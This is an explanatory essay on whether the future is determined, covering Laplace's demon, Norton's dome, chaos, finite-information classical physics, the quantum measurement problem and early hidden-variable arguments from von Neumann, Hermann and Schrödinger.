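# Is the Future Already Determined? Determinism, Quantum Physics and Open Outcomes

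## What it means for the future to be determined, settled or open

Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, allows only one future. If it is false, the state of the world this morning and the laws allow more than one version of next Tuesday. The idea is ancient, but it became precise only in the eighteenth century, after Newton's mechanics made it possible to calculate the motions of planets years ahead. Quantum mechanics, the theory of atoms and light developed in the 1920s, put determinism in doubt because it often gives only probabilities for what a single atom will do. Physicists and philosophers still disagree about whether the world is deterministic and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* notes, even about whether anyone could find out.

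People outside philosophy usually ask whether the future is "open", which can mean two things. The future might be undetermined, meaning that the present and the laws of nature allow more than one future. Or it might be unsettled, meaning that there is no fact yet about what will happen. People confuse both ideas with two different ones, that the future can't be predicted and that it isn't fated.

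### Laplace's picture

The French mathematician and astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace gave determinism its classic statement in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation, 1902), which grew out of a lecture of 1795. He imagined an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the position of every thing at one instant, and can carry out any calculation. For it "nothing would be uncertain", and it would see the future as clearly as the past. Later writers call this intelligence Laplace's demon.

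Laplace's evidence was astronomy. Edmond Halley had recognised the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 as one comet and predicted its return for the end of 1758 or the start of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path and predicted that it would pass closest to the sun near the beginning of April 1759. Laplace extrapolated from astronomy to claim that a single molecule of air follows a path just as regular as a planet's, and that the only difference between them is our ignorance.

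On this picture, probability measures only ignorance. Laplace's example has three urns, one full of black balls and two full of white. For someone who knows only this, the probability that a ball from the third urn is black is one third. It rises to one half if she learns that the first urn holds white balls, and to certainty if she learns that the second does too. The contents of the third urn stay the same throughout. Laplace rejected the rival notion of *objective chance*, a probability that belongs to the world and would remain however much anyone learned.

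### States, laws and matching worlds

Defining determinism through Laplace's demon wrongly makes it depend on what some mind could know. Modern definitions use states and laws instead, and a thrown ball can illustrate both.

Throw a ball straight up at 20 metres per second. Leave out the air, round gravity to 10 metres per second per second, and its height after *t* seconds is 20*t* − 5*t*² metres. After one second it is 15 metres up and rising at 10 metres per second. After three seconds it is 15 metres up again, and falling at 10 metres per second. So the height alone does not fix what comes next. Height and velocity together do. The *state* of the ball is the full list of its properties at a moment that bear on its motion, here height and velocity, and the state of the world is the same kind of list for everything there is. (It would be cheating to define the state as "whatever fixes the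 future", since determinism would then be true by definition. The question is whether even the full list leaves more than one continuation.)

A *law* limits which whole histories are possible (Chen, 2023, *Laws of Physics*). For example, anyone can draw a curve on which a ball hovers for a minute and then shoots sideways, but the law of gravity rules out that curve and nearly every other.

A world is deterministic if any other world with the same laws that matches it at one time matches it at all later times. A "world" here means the entire history of a universe, real or merely possible. Chen's version is slightly stronger because it requires two worlds that match at any time to match at all times, including earlier ones. If one plots the ball's height against its velocity, any two throws trace either the same curve or curves that never meet. Bishop, in *Determinism and Indeterminism*, compares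 a deterministic system to a film that shows the same pictures every time it is restarted from the same frame.

Determinism in this sense is conditional on the starting point. It does not imply that the ball had to leave the hand at 20 metres per second, since the laws would also have allowed 25. The physicist Roger Penrose used the term "strong determinism" for the much stronger thesis that the laws permit only one complete history, including its starting point. Hardly anything in the usual debate depends on that thesis.

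The state must also cover a large region of space. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Mary, who steps outside, notices a bright blue star and decides to stay out a little longer. A month earlier, the starlight she noticed was still outside the solar system, so a complete description of the solar system at that time would not have fixed what she did. If nothing travels faster than light, a description that fixed her decision would have to extend a light-month in every direction, and one that fixed the whole future would have to cover all of space.

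It is not always clear whether two possible worlds match. Suppose a world has one particle on the left and an identical one on the right, and the two are swapped. Halvorson, Manchak and Weatherall (2025), in *Deterministic Theories*, point out that philosophers disagree about whether the result is a different world, and that a verdict on determinism can depend on the answer. They would rather ask whether a *theory* is deterministic, which a mathematician can check once someone has written the theory down precisely. That seems the right place to start. But a verdict on a theory applies to the world only if the theory is true and complete, and people dispute whether quantum mechanics is complete.

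### Prediction and fate

In *Determinism Beyond Time Evolution*, Adlam (2022) distinguishes determinism, which depends on the way the world really is, from predictability, which depends on what somebody can find out and compute.

A future can be determined and still unpredictable. Some systems are so sensitive to their starting conditions that no feasible measurement would be precise enough to predict them. A deeper obstacle is that a machine inside a universe cannot correctly answer every question about its own future. Suppose a clockwork universe contains a predicting machine that lights a lamp for yes and leaves it dark for no, and someone asks it, "When you have answered, will your lamp be dark?" If it lights the lamp, it has answered yes, but the lamp is not dark. If it leaves the lamp dark, it has answered no, but the lamp is dark. Either answer is wrong, although the machine's gears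 determined which one it would give. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) presents a general theorem in this spirit, which shows that even a universe like a giant clock could not contain an intellect that reliably predicts its future, so Laplace's demon could not exist inside the universe it predicts.

A world that is largely predictable but not deterministic is easier to imagine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a world that would be deterministic except that once every thousand years, somewhere in a region a thousand light-years in radius, a particle pops into existence for no reason. Determinism is false in that world, but its astronomers would predict eclipses as well as ours do.

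*Fatalism* is the view that what will happen will happen whatever anyone does or chooses. The standard example is Oedipus, who is fated to kill his father and marry his mother whatever he does to avoid it. A contributor to AskPhilosophers contrasts this with a student's exam grade. If the grade is fated, studying makes no difference to it, but if it is merely determined, it depends on whether she studies. The past may well have determined that she would study, but her grade would have been worse if she hadn't. So an event can be determined without being fated. It can also be fated without being determined, as it would be if the gods made sure that Oedipus reached Thebes but threw dice to choose his route.

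As a doctrine about everything, fatalism has little going for it. Craig (1998), in *Fatalism*, finds the idea that human action has no influence on the future "barely coherent", and suspects that it only expresses resignation. About particular things it can be perfectly correct. Halley's comet was coming back in 1759 whatever anyone in Paris decided, and Laplace remarks that nobody prayed for the planets to stop. (An older argument for fatalism, which Aristotle discussed, starts from the truth of statements about tomorrow and does not mention laws of nature at all.)

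### Settled without being determined

The future is *settled* if there is already a fact about what will happen, whether or not the laws of nature determine it. Grandjean (2019), in *How is the asymmetry between the open future and the fixed past*, gives two examples. It is settled that he will die someday, and unsettled whether the first astronaut on Mars will be a woman. The second could be unsettled only in the sense that we don't know the answer, but Grandjean thinks people ordinarily mean more than that. Someone who calls tomorrow's football match open means that there is no fact yet about the score, not just that she doesn't know it.

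The future can be settled even if some events are random, as the physicist Anthony Sudbery (2010) shows in *The Everett-Wheeler interpretation and the open future*. A theory on which a die lands by objective chance permits many complete histories that share one past and then diverge, with a four tomorrow in one and a six in another. People who use such theories normally assume that only one of these histories is real. In that case, Sudbery writes, "the future is fixed even though it is not determined". If the real history contains a four, the die will land on four tomorrow, even though nothing today makes it do so. Similarly, yesterday's throw may have been pure chance, but there is now a fact about how it landed. Believers in a *block universe*, in which past, present and future events are all equally real, say the same of tomorrow's throw. Proof that nature is random would therefore refute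 determinism without establishing whether the future is settled.

Torre, in *The Open Future*, gives two further reasons not to equate openness with ignorance or randomness. A man with severe amnesia may know as little about his past as about his future, yet he will still think of the past as fixed. And if the laws are indeterministic, the present state is compatible with several pasts as well as several futures, so randomness by itself does not explain why only the future strikes us as open. Torre suspects that the future ordinarily feels open because we can affect it, as when we keep milk from spilling. This is a reasonable explanation of the feeling, but it does not show whether the future is determined or whether it is settled.

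### One silver atom

In 1922, Otto Stern and Walther Gerlach carried out an experiment in Frankfurt that physicists soon came to treat as a model case of quantum measurement, according to *The Stern-Gerlach Experiment Revisited* (2016). *The Stern-Gerlach Experiment* (Bernstein, 2010) describes how they heated silver in a furnace to about 1,300 kelvin, let the atoms out through narrow slits at roughly a kilometre per second, and sent the beam past a magnet whose field was stronger on one side. A silver atom behaves like a tiny magnet, so an uneven field pushes it off course. If the tiny magnets had pointed in all directions, the atoms would have landed in one continuous smear, but they landed in two separate bands. Physicists later traced the effect to the *spin* of the atom's outermost electron, a built-in magnetic property that nobody knew of in 1922.

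A magnet laid on its side sorts the atoms into a left-hand and a right-hand beam. Quantum theory assigns every atom in the left-hand beam the same spin state, yet when those atoms pass one by one through an upright magnet, some go up and others go down, in no discernible order. Of a thousand atoms, about 500 will go up, give or take 16 or so. Physicists can easily predict that approximate total, but nobody has ever managed to predict which way a single atom will go.

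Suppose a woman called Ana has been offered a job abroad and cannot decide whether to take it. She asks a laboratory to send one such atom through the upright magnet. She will take the job if the atom goes up and stay if it goes down.

The theory describes her atom by a *quantum state*, or wavefunction, the mathematical object from which physicists calculate the probabilities of measurement results. Before the atom reaches the upright magnet, its state is

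0.707 (up) + 0.707 (down)

where 0.707 is one divided by the square root of two. A state that combines alternatives like this is a *superposition*. The *Born rule* turns it into probabilities: the probability of a result is the squared size of its part of the state, and 0.707 squared is one half. Had the numbers been 0.6 and 0.8, Ana would have had a 36 per cent chance of leaving and a 64 per cent chance of staying.

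Atoms in a superposition of up and down behave differently from a mixture in which each atom is already up or down before anyone measures it. If the left-hand beam were such a mixture, a second sideways magnet would split it half left and half right, but all of it goes left again. Changing the plus sign in the state to a minus leaves the odds of up and down the same, but every atom then goes right. The superposition therefore contains something that the odds of up and down leave out. Some further property might still decide where each atom goes, but it cannot be as simple as a hidden label reading "up" or "down".

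### The measurement problem

A quantum state left to itself changes according to the *Schrödinger equation*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical Issues in Quantum Theory* highlights two features of this equation. It is deterministic, meaning that the state at one time fixes the state at every other time, just as a ball's height and velocity at one time fix its height and velocity at every other time. It is also linear, meaning that each part of a superposition changes separately and the results add up to the new state.

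Linearity is where the trouble starts. Send in an atom that is certain to go up: the detector shows "up" and Ana packs. Send in an atom that is certain to go down: the detector shows "down" and Ana unpacks. Detectors and people consist of atoms, so the same equation ought to cover them. Then, for the superposed atom, it yields

0.707 (atom up, detector "up", Ana leaves) + 0.707 (atom down, detector "down", Ana stays)

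and nothing in the equation removes either half. Yet the laboratory reports a single result and Ana either leaves or does not.

The textbook remedy is *collapse*. When a measurement is made, physicists replace the old state with the part that corresponds to the observed result, and the Born rule gives the probability of each result. This procedure works extremely well, but the Schrödinger equation cannot produce it, as Bernstein proves in a couple of lines. The overlap between two quantum states is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perfectly distinguishable, and the equation never changes it. Two identical starting states therefore stay identical, whereas collapse would take one of them to "up" and the other to "down". The *measurement problem* is that the basic equation is deterministic, the results look random, and the standard theory connects the two with a rule that does not follow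 from the equation.

The founders of quantum mechanics disagreed about what the rule describes. Paul Dirac thought collapse was a real jump caused by measurement. John von Neumann thought the line between the observed system and the observer was partly a matter of choice, and that one could draw it at the detector, at Ana's retina, or further in. The choice makes almost no difference to practical predictions, so working physicists can ignore it. Others think the quantum state represents only what someone knows, so Ana's collapse is like learning what is in the urn. But this raises the question of what fact there was for her to learn.

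*Decoherence* helps with part of the problem. When a superposition comes into contact with its surroundings, its parts stop interfering with each other and, for all practical purposes, behave as separate alternatives. Undoing the split is hard even before the atom meets a detector. Bernstein reports a calculation by Julian Schwinger and others that restoring the original state to 99 per cent accuracy would require controlling the magnets to one part in 100,000. Once the air, the detector and Ana are involved, it is practically impossible. This explains why nobody sees a blur of two Anas, but decoherence leaves both terms in the sum and does not select one.

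John Bell, the Northern Irish physicist, concluded that either the quantum state is incomplete or the Schrödinger equation is not quite right. Pilot-wave theory adds definite particle positions to the state, while collapse theories change the equation. The many-worlds interpretation does neither, and on this view both halves of the sum are real, Ana leaving and Ana staying.

Suppose the atom goes up, and Ana leaves. By the definition of determinism, to say that the atom could have gone down is to say that it goes down in some possible world with the same laws and the same complete state until the atom reached the magnet. Whether there is such a world depends on whether the quantum state was the complete state.

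If Sudbery's single real history is the right picture, "Ana will leave" was already true at breakfast, even if nothing had yet determined the atom's path. Sudbery prefers a version of the many-worlds view, on which the Schrödinger equation determines the total state but there is no such thing as what *her* future will be. This is the reverse combination, since the whole is determined but the future of the person inside it is unsettled.

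Was the choice hers? It was not fate, since she would have stayed if she had agreed to the opposite rule. She also picked the rule herself and could have dropped it when the laboratory rang. The remaining question is whether she could have done so with her brain and the rest of the world exactly as they were when the phone rang.

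## Whether classical physics was deterministic

Del Santo (2020), in *Indeterminism, causality and information*, describes a tradition among physicists that classical physics, meaning Newton's mechanics and Maxwell's theory of electricity and magnetism, was perfectly deterministic, and that chance first entered physics with quantum mechanics in the 1920s. Classical physics is deterministic for nearly every system that a physics student meets, but there are some strange exceptions, and a few physicists think its determinism depends on an assumption that nobody could ever check.

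### Why one start usually has one outcome

Newton's second law gives a body's acceleration from the force on it, and the force usually depends on the body's position. Someone who knows a ball's position and velocity can therefore work out both a moment later, then a moment after that, and so on. This suggests that only one path is possible. The usual proof assumes that the force does not change too abruptly from place to place. More exactly, it assumes the Lipschitz condition, which says that the difference in force between two nearby places never exceeds some fixed multiple of the distance between them.

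Suppose two motions obey the same law, and let *D* be the gap between their states. Under the Lipschitz condition, the gap grows at a rate of at most *L* times *D*, where *L* is a fixed number. A gap that starts at size *A* is therefore at most *A*e^(*Lt*) after time *t*. If the two motions start in the same state, *A* is zero, so the gap stays at zero and the motions are identical. Springs, pendulums and planets that don't collide all meet the condition.

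Nineteenth-century physicists usually treated determinism as something that physics presupposes and did not mainly rely on this sort of proof, as van Strien (2014) found in *The Norton Dome and the Nineteenth Century Foundations of Determinism*. An equation with several solutions therefore did not necessarily threaten determinism. The French mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson had already come across such equations early in the century.

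### Norton's dome

The best-known modern example comes from John Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh. Norton, in *The Dome*, imagines a point-like mass at rest on top of a frictionless dome. Let *r* be the distance from the top, measured along the surface, and let the surface lie (2/3*g*)*r*^(3/2) below the top at that distance, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. With this shape, gravity pulls the mass outward with an acceleration equal to the square root of *r*:

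r″ = √r

Here r″ is the acceleration. At the very top *r* is zero, so there is no pull, and one solution is that the mass stays there for ever (*r* = 0). But there is another kind of solution, in which the mass stays at the top until some time *T* and then slides off:

r = (t − T)⁴/144 for times t after T

Differentiating the distance, (t − T)⁴/144, gives a speed of (t − T)³/36, and differentiating again gives an acceleration of (t − T)²/12. The square root of the distance is also (t − T)²/12, so the equation holds. In metres and seconds, the mass is about 7 millimetres from the top one second after it sets off, 11 centimetres after two seconds, and a metre after about three and a half.

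*T* can be any time, and the mass can slide off in any direction. The uniqueness proof doesn't apply because the force rises too abruptly near the top. One centimetre out (*r* = 0.01), the square root of *r* is 10 times *r*. A tenth of a millimetre out, it is 100 times *r*. The ratio grows without limit closer to the top, so no fixed multiple of *r* is at least as large as the square root of *r* everywhere near the top.

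Nothing pushes the mass at time *T*, and nothing about the dome changes then, but Norton shows that the mass's motion still obeys Newton's first law, that a body at rest stays at rest unless a force acts on it. At *T* the mass is at the top, where the force on it and its acceleration are both zero. At every later instant there is a force and a matching acceleration. The motion has no first instant at which to look for a cause, because the mass has already moved at every instant between *T* and any later one.

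Newton's theory does not give probabilities for the departure either. Since the dome is symmetrical, it would be natural to treat all directions as equally likely, but the departure time is harder. If every second of an endless future were equally likely, each would have to have probability zero, so the chance that the mass ever leaves would also be zero. One could instead suppose that the mass has a constant chance of leaving each second, as a radioactive atom has of decaying, but nothing in the set-up fixes that chance.

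Norton also makes the motion seem less strange by considering it in reverse. A mass slid up from the rim at exactly the right speed comes to a halt at the top. Newton's laws work equally well backwards, so they also allow the mass to sit at the top and then slide down. This argument works because the mass reaches the top of Norton's dome in a finite time, whereas on a hemisphere it would take forever.

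In *Norton's Slippery Slope*, Malament (2007) answers "It depends" to the question of whether the dome is a fair test of Newtonian mechanics. He traces the failure of uniqueness to the summit, where the curvature of the surface is infinite. On any surface whose curvature is finite and varies continuously, the motion is unique. The infinite curvature also makes the dome "infinitely slippery" at the summit. A particle passing over it at any speed flies off, because gravity cannot bend its path sharply enough to keep it on the surface. So one could equally well treat the summit as a golf tee, which a moving particle leaves in free fall and on which a particle at rest stays put. Under the original analysis, a particle at rest on the summit can start moving. Malament doubts that anyone has a clear enough idea of a "Newtonian system" to say which analysis is right.

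Norton (2008), in an article also called *The Dome*, replies that textbooks use equally rough idealisations, such as a table with a perfectly sharp edge, and that critics seem to object to his only because they want to save determinism. He agrees that no such dome could exist, since quantum mechanics does not allow anyone to place a mass exactly at rest exactly at the top. But his claim is about what Newton's theory implies, and a theory can have strange implications if it is false.

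A recent result narrows the example considerably. Chen and Kuo (2026), in *Finite Bodies on Norton's Dome*, replace the point with a ball and prove that a ball of any size, however small, stays where it is. The centre of the ball starts one radius above the summit and can never come closer to it than that, or the summit would be inside the ball. It follows that when the centre has moved a small distance *D*, it has dropped by at most *D*² divided by twice the radius. That is so small a drop that the energy it releases allows a speed of at most a fixed multiple of *D*. For a marble with a radius of one centimetre, the multiple is about 31 per second. But a gap that starts at zero and grows no faster than a fixed multiple of itself never opens, as in the uniqueness proof, so the marble never sets off. (A marble that someone nudges will of course roll down.)

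The dome therefore needs a true point particle as well as infinite curvature. Chen and Kuo's proof concerns bodies resting on a support, so it does not cover another of Norton's examples, a point charge at the centre of a cloud of like charge whose density grows without limit towards the middle. That example leads to the same equation, but it also involves an infinity. Newton's three laws do not seem to guarantee determinism by themselves, and failures like the dome seem to need something infinitely small or infinitely sharp.

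### Particles from infinity, and black holes

Newtonian mechanics can also fail to be deterministic because it has no speed limit. In 1988 the mathematician Jeff Xia proved that five point particles, acting on each other only by gravity and never colliding, can send one another infinitely far away in a finite time. Newton's laws also allow the reverse motion, in which space is completely empty at one moment and at every later moment contains five particles that have rushed in from infinity. Philosophers call these particles "space invaders". An empty universe could also stay empty, so its state at that moment does not determine its future.

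Malament again says it depends, this time on whether the number of particles is a fixed feature of a system. Physicists usually assume that it is. On that assumption, an empty universe and a universe with five particles are different systems, and neither has two possible futures. This saves determinism by adding an assumption to Newton's laws.

Einstein's special theory of relativity removes this problem for determinism in Newtonian physics, because nothing can travel faster than light. Light waves are an especially good example. As Smeenk and Wüthrich (2020) explain in *Determinism and General Relativity*, the state of the waves throughout a region at one time determines their later state at every point that no signal from outside the region could have reached.

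General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, is less favorable to determinism. In it, matter bends space and time, and some of the resulting geometries contain regions that the state of the universe at an earlier time does not determine. In the standard solution for a rotating black hole, for example, an astronaut who falls in passes a second, inner horizon. Beyond it, signals can reach her from a singularity, a place where the equations break down, and nothing in the universe she left behind determines those signals. Smeenk and Wüthrich write that in such cases everything inside the determined region is compatible with several different continuations beyond it.

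Physicists could simply rule out such solutions, but that would be assuming determinism. They could instead try to prove that the troublesome regions are unstable, so that the slightest disturbance, such as a little stray light falling in after the astronaut, would destroy them. Roger Penrose's "cosmic censorship" conjecture reflects this hope. A future theory that combines gravity with quantum mechanics might also exclude these regions. In any case, an astronaut who stays outside the black hole would not encounter this indeterminism.

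The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a subtler puzzle, the "hole argument". General relativity allows everything inside some future region to be shifted relative to the bare points of space and time without changing anything measurable. If the shifted version counts as a different future, the theory is indeterministic. Asking whether it does is much like asking whether swapping two identical particles makes a different world, and many philosophers answer no.

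### Chaos

The uniqueness proof allows a nonzero gap between two motions to grow. In a *chaotic* system, tiny gaps grow exponentially. According to *Quantum Chaos and Quantum Randomness* (2019), the Bernoulli map may be the simplest example. It doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. Starting from 0.2, it gives 0.4, then 0.8, then 0.6 (from 1.6), then 0.2 again, and the cycle repeats.

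Now suppose that the true value is 0.2 but somebody measures it as 0.2001 and uses that to make a forecast.

| Steps | True value | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2001 | 0.0001 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2016 | 0.0016 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.2256 | 0.0256 |
| 12 | 0.2 | 0.6096 | 0.4096 |

The error doubles at every step, so ten steps multiply it by 1,024 and remove about three decimal places of precision. An error in the fourth decimal place ruined the forecast within about a dozen steps, and a forecast a hundred steps ahead would need about thirty correct places.

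In binary, doubling a number moves its digits one place to the left, and the rule then drops the digit in front. So each step brings forward a digit that used to be too small to matter. Newtonian systems can magnify errors in the same way, though they don't drop digits. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a ball on a frictionless billiard table with a round obstacle in the middle. Two shots that start almost identically will be on very different courses after a few bounces off the obstacle.

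Chaotic systems are still deterministic. Starting from exactly 0.2 always gives exactly 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6. But chaos can make a deterministic system hard to distinguish from a random one. The philosopher Patrick Suppes argued that for some processes no number of observations could decide between the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia advises caution about this claim. Someone who records every thirty seconds which quarter of the billiard table the ball is in will get a list that looks random, but the list won't look random if she divides the table into two-centimetre squares and records the ball's position ten times a second.

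### Do exact starting states exist?

Chaos is compatible with determinism only if the starting state is exact. Van der Lugt (2020), in *Indeterministic finite-precision physics and intuitionistic mathematics*, uses the example of a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another. Its starting position can be written as an endless decimal. Because the pendulum is chaotic, the thousandth digit will eventually make a visible difference to where it swings. On the standard view that digit already has a value today, but perhaps it doesn't have one yet.

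Erwin Schrödinger, whose equation governs the quantum state, argued in a lecture in Berlin in June 1931 that "classical mechanics itself is indeterminate". Del Santo and Gisin (2026) recount his arguments in *Was Schrödinger ever a determinist?* He held that people think otherwise only because of an "artifice", the exact velocity. Newton defined velocity by dividing a distance by a time and letting both shrink to zero, and Schrödinger suspected that this might be inadmissible in physics. He also suggested that a description of nature is a list of answers to yes-or-no questions. He thought this list can only be finite, whereas exact values would require an infinite one. He had learned to doubt determinism from his teacher Franz Exner in Vienna, well before quantum mechanics.

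Max Born, after whom the rule for quantum probabilities is named, independently reached a similar view in 1955. He pointed out that no measurement could distinguish a length of exactly π centimetres from one of π cut off after enough decimal places. He concluded that calling a quantity's value completely definite has no physical meaning.

Del Santo and Gisin gave the idea its modern form in *Physics without Determinism* (2019). They argue that a finite region of space can hold only a finite amount of information. An exact position is a *real number*, which has endlessly many decimal places, and nearly all real numbers contain infinite information. So nothing in a finite region has an exact position. Because chaotic motion eventually depends on digits that do not exist yet, they conclude that the present does not determine the future, even in classical physics.

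Del Santo and Gisin support finite information partly by citing the Bekenstein bound, which limits the information in a region according to its size and energy. For one kilogram within a radius of one metre, the limit is about 2.6 × 10⁴³ bits. But the formula divides by Planck's constant, which sets the scale of quantum effects. In a purely classical world that constant would be zero and there would be no limit. So the bound may be a reason to doubt that exact states exist in our world, but it is an odd reason to reinterpret Newton's theory. They also cite the argument that Laplace's demon would need a larger physical memory than the matter in the universe could provide. That limits what the demon could know, but determinism doesn't require a demon. Van der Lugt, who tries to develop their theory, still finds the usual physical arguments against real numbers incorrect or at least incomplete.

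The claim about real numbers is mathematically correct. A short computer program can produce the digits of π, but a real number picked at random almost certainly has digits that no program can produce. It is less clear that a stone with an exact position therefore contains infinite information. Writing down the position would take endless digits, but the stone can have that position without the digits being written anywhere. Kwok (2020), in *Should Classical Physics Be Interpreted Indeterministically?*, objects more broadly that the argument is aimed at a strawman of the standard deterministic view.

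Experiments cannot settle whether the distant digits exist, because checking a digit means measuring it, and both sides agree that a measured digit has a value. Van der Lugt concludes that the choice between the theories can only rest on which is more natural or elegant.

Even if finite regions hold only finite information, it doesn't follow that the future is undetermined. A computer simulation that uses only whole numbers contains finite information at every step, and it gives the same result every time. Del Santo and Gisin consider a similar case, a physics in which all quantities are fractions, and accept that it would not seem to remove determinism. They reject it for other reasons. An exact square with sides of length one could not exist, because its diagonal would be √2, which is not a fraction. The equations of motion would also turn fractions into numbers that aren't fractions. These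 are good objections to fractions, but they don't rule out every deterministic world with finite information.

Their own proposal is the *finite-information quantity*. Its first binary digits are definitely 0 or 1. Each of the next few has only a *propensity*, an objective tendency to become 1, which might be 0.7. All later digits are equally likely to become 0 or 1. If such a quantity starts with thirteen definite digits, then after thirteen steps of the Bernoulli map its first digit is one that had no definite value at the start, so chance has to determine it.

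Fraser and Miller show in *From Classical to Quantum Indeterminacy, and Back* that a theory can limit the precision of classical quantities, keep Newton's equations, and remain deterministic. To get an undetermined future, Del Santo and Gisin have to add a rule by which the unspecified digits acquire values at random. This weakens their argument a good deal, because the randomness is a further assumption and does not follow from finite information.

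*Comment on "Physics without determinism"* (Callegaro, Pennecchi and Bich, 2020) shows that the definition also has a flaw, because a quantity can fit it in one unit but not in another. The paper's example multiplies a quantity by three, as in converting yards to feet. Take a length in yards whose first two binary digits are 0 and whose other digits are each equally likely to be 0 or 1. It is less than a quarter of a yard, which is three quarters of a foot. In feet, the first binary digit counts halves and the second counts quarters. Each of them is 1 a third of the time, so if they were independent, both would be 1 one time in nine. But they are never both 1, because the length would then be at least three quarters of a foot. A list of separate propensities leaves out this connection between the digits.

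Del Santo and Gisin (2020) conceded the point in their *Reply to a "Comment on 'Physics without determinism'"*. They wrote that they had made the digits independent only to give a simple example, and that the core idea requires only that the total information be finite. They sketched a version in which a new random bit appears at every tick of time and each digit is the majority vote of the last few bits, which links neighbouring digits. They left open how many bits each vote should include.

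Gisin has since turned to intuitionism, a branch of mathematics in which a number's digits come into being one after another. *Naturalistic intuitionism for physics* (Bentzen, Del Santo and Gisin, 2025) develops a philosophy for it, although van der Lugt's earlier attempt to express finite precision in this way had run into conceptual contradictions. The latest statement of the view, *From Quantum Cryptography to Intuitionism and beyond* (Gisin, 2026), uses a simulation of the Lorenz system, a chaotic model. Four starting points, too close together to tell apart on the screen, drift apart until two are on the side that represents a hot day and two on the side that represents a cold one. If the real starting state was no more precise than the four points taken together, chance must at some moment select hot or cold. Gisin writes that he does not know when this happens, and he recognises this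 as a classical version of the measurement problem. This is a disadvantage of the proposal, because standard classical physics has no such problem.

Gisin calls the infinite digits of real numbers the "hidden variables" of classical mechanics, because they restore determinism and nobody can ever observe them all. Fraser and Miller accept the comparison only in part. Assigning values to the undetermined digits of a classical quantity changes none of the theory's predictions, but in quantum mechanics a theorem rules out the equally simple way of assigning values.

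## Whether hidden causes could decide quantum outcomes

A tossed coin looks random because nobody measures the push and the air closely enough to predict how it will land. Likewise, some property that the quantum state leaves out might decide whether Ana's atom goes up or down. The Born rule's one half would then measure only ignorance, as probability did with Laplace's urns. Physicists call such a property a *hidden variable*. *Schrödinger's unpublished hidden-variable model in the 1944–45 debate* (Del Santo, 2026) mentions two early attempts at such a theory, one that Louis de Broglie published in 1927 and one that Einstein never published.

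### Von Neumann's proof and Hermann's objection

In 1932 John von Neumann published what many physicists took for a proof that hidden variables were impossible. For example, suppose an experimenter measures an atom's spin with a sideways magnet, recording +1 for left or −1 for right, then does the same for up and down with an upright magnet. Quantum theory also contains a quantity that is the sum of these two. Measuring it takes a third magnet, tilted halfway between the others, and the result is always +1.41 or −1.41 (the square root of two).

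The averages still add up. Atoms from the left-hand beam always give +1 when measured sideways and average 0 when measured upright, and their results for the sum average exactly 1.

Von Neumann assumed that averages add up like this in every possible group of atoms. In a group whose members shared all their hidden variables as well as their quantum state, every atom would respond identically, so each average would be the value that every atom has. But two values that are each +1 or −1 add up to 2, 0 or −2, never 1.41. Under his assumption, no such group can exist, and neither can hidden variables that fix every result.

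The German philosopher Grete Hermann found the gap in the proof in 1935. Quantum theory guarantees that averages add up for atoms that share a quantum state. She objected that nobody had shown the same for atoms sorted more finely, by properties still unknown. *Hidden Variables* (2024) sets out her objection in detail. There is also little reason to expect the averages to add up for such atoms, because the tilted magnet is a separate apparatus, and an atom's response to it need not be the sum of its responses to the other two. Physicists nevertheless went on citing the proof, as *Grete Hermann* (2008) relates. John Bell made a closely related criticism in 1966 and later called the proof "foolish".

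Scholars still disagree about whether von Neumann made a mistake. Dieks (2018), in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*, argues that von Neumann claimed only that a hidden-variable theory would have to abandon the mathematical structure of quantum mechanics, which is true, and that Hermann and Bell both missed this. Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, reply that Hermann and Bell read him correctly and that his proof does have a gap. Von Neumann wrote that it would be an exaggeration to call causality finished, but added that there was "no reason and no excuse" to go on talking about it. Neither side thinks the proof rules out every kind of hidden variable.

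### Schrödinger's photons

In May 1943 the British mathematician Edmund Whittaker gave a simpler argument in a lecture in London. It concerns photons, the particles of light, meeting a polarising filter like those in some sunglasses. A photon passes with probability cos²φ, where φ is the angle between its polarisation and the filter's axis. If each photon carried a hidden label, "pass" or "stop", then with the filter at 30 degrees, 75 in every hundred would have to carry "pass", because cos²φ is 0.75. At 60 degrees, only 25 would. An experimenter can turn the filter while the photons are in flight, but this can't change the labels they already carry. Whittaker concluded that hidden causes were impossible.

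The lecture led to a debate in the journal *Nature* in 1944 and 1945. Erwin Schrödinger drafted a reply but never published it, and Del Santo published the first transcription in October 2026. Schrödinger blamed the absurd result on the assumption that the hidden variable has only two values. He instead gave each photon a number λ (lambda), spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let the photon pass if

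λ ≥ sin²φ

At 30 degrees, sin²φ is 0.25, so photons with λ between 0.25 and 1 pass. They make up 75 per cent of the total, as quantum theory predicts. If someone turns the filter to 60 degrees at the last moment, each photon keeps its λ, but the threshold rises to 0.75 and 25 per cent pass.

A second filter causes trouble. If it is turned 30 degrees further than the first, it should stop a quarter of the photons that reach it. But they all have a λ of at least 0.25, or they would not have passed the first filter, so they would all pass the second. Schrödinger therefore added a rule for how λ changes when a photon passes a filter:

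new λ = (λ − sin²φ) / cos²φ

This stretches the range from 0.25 to 1 to run from 0 to 1. The numbers are evenly spread again, so the second filter stops a quarter of the photons after all.

| λ at first filter | First filter (30°) | New λ | Second filter (30° further) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | stopped | – | – |
| 0.40 | passes | 0.20 | stopped |
| 0.50 | passes | 0.33 | passes |
| 0.90 | passes | 0.87 | passes |

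Chance plays no part at any stage. A similar rule works for Ana's atom, which carries a number λ and goes up if λ is at least 0.5. Half of all such atoms go up, and the number her atom carried before it reached the magnet determined whether she would leave.

Del Santo points out that classical objects can also need more than a two-way label. If someone can raise or lower the floor while a coin is in the air, no single label of "heads" or "tails" can be right for every height of the floor.

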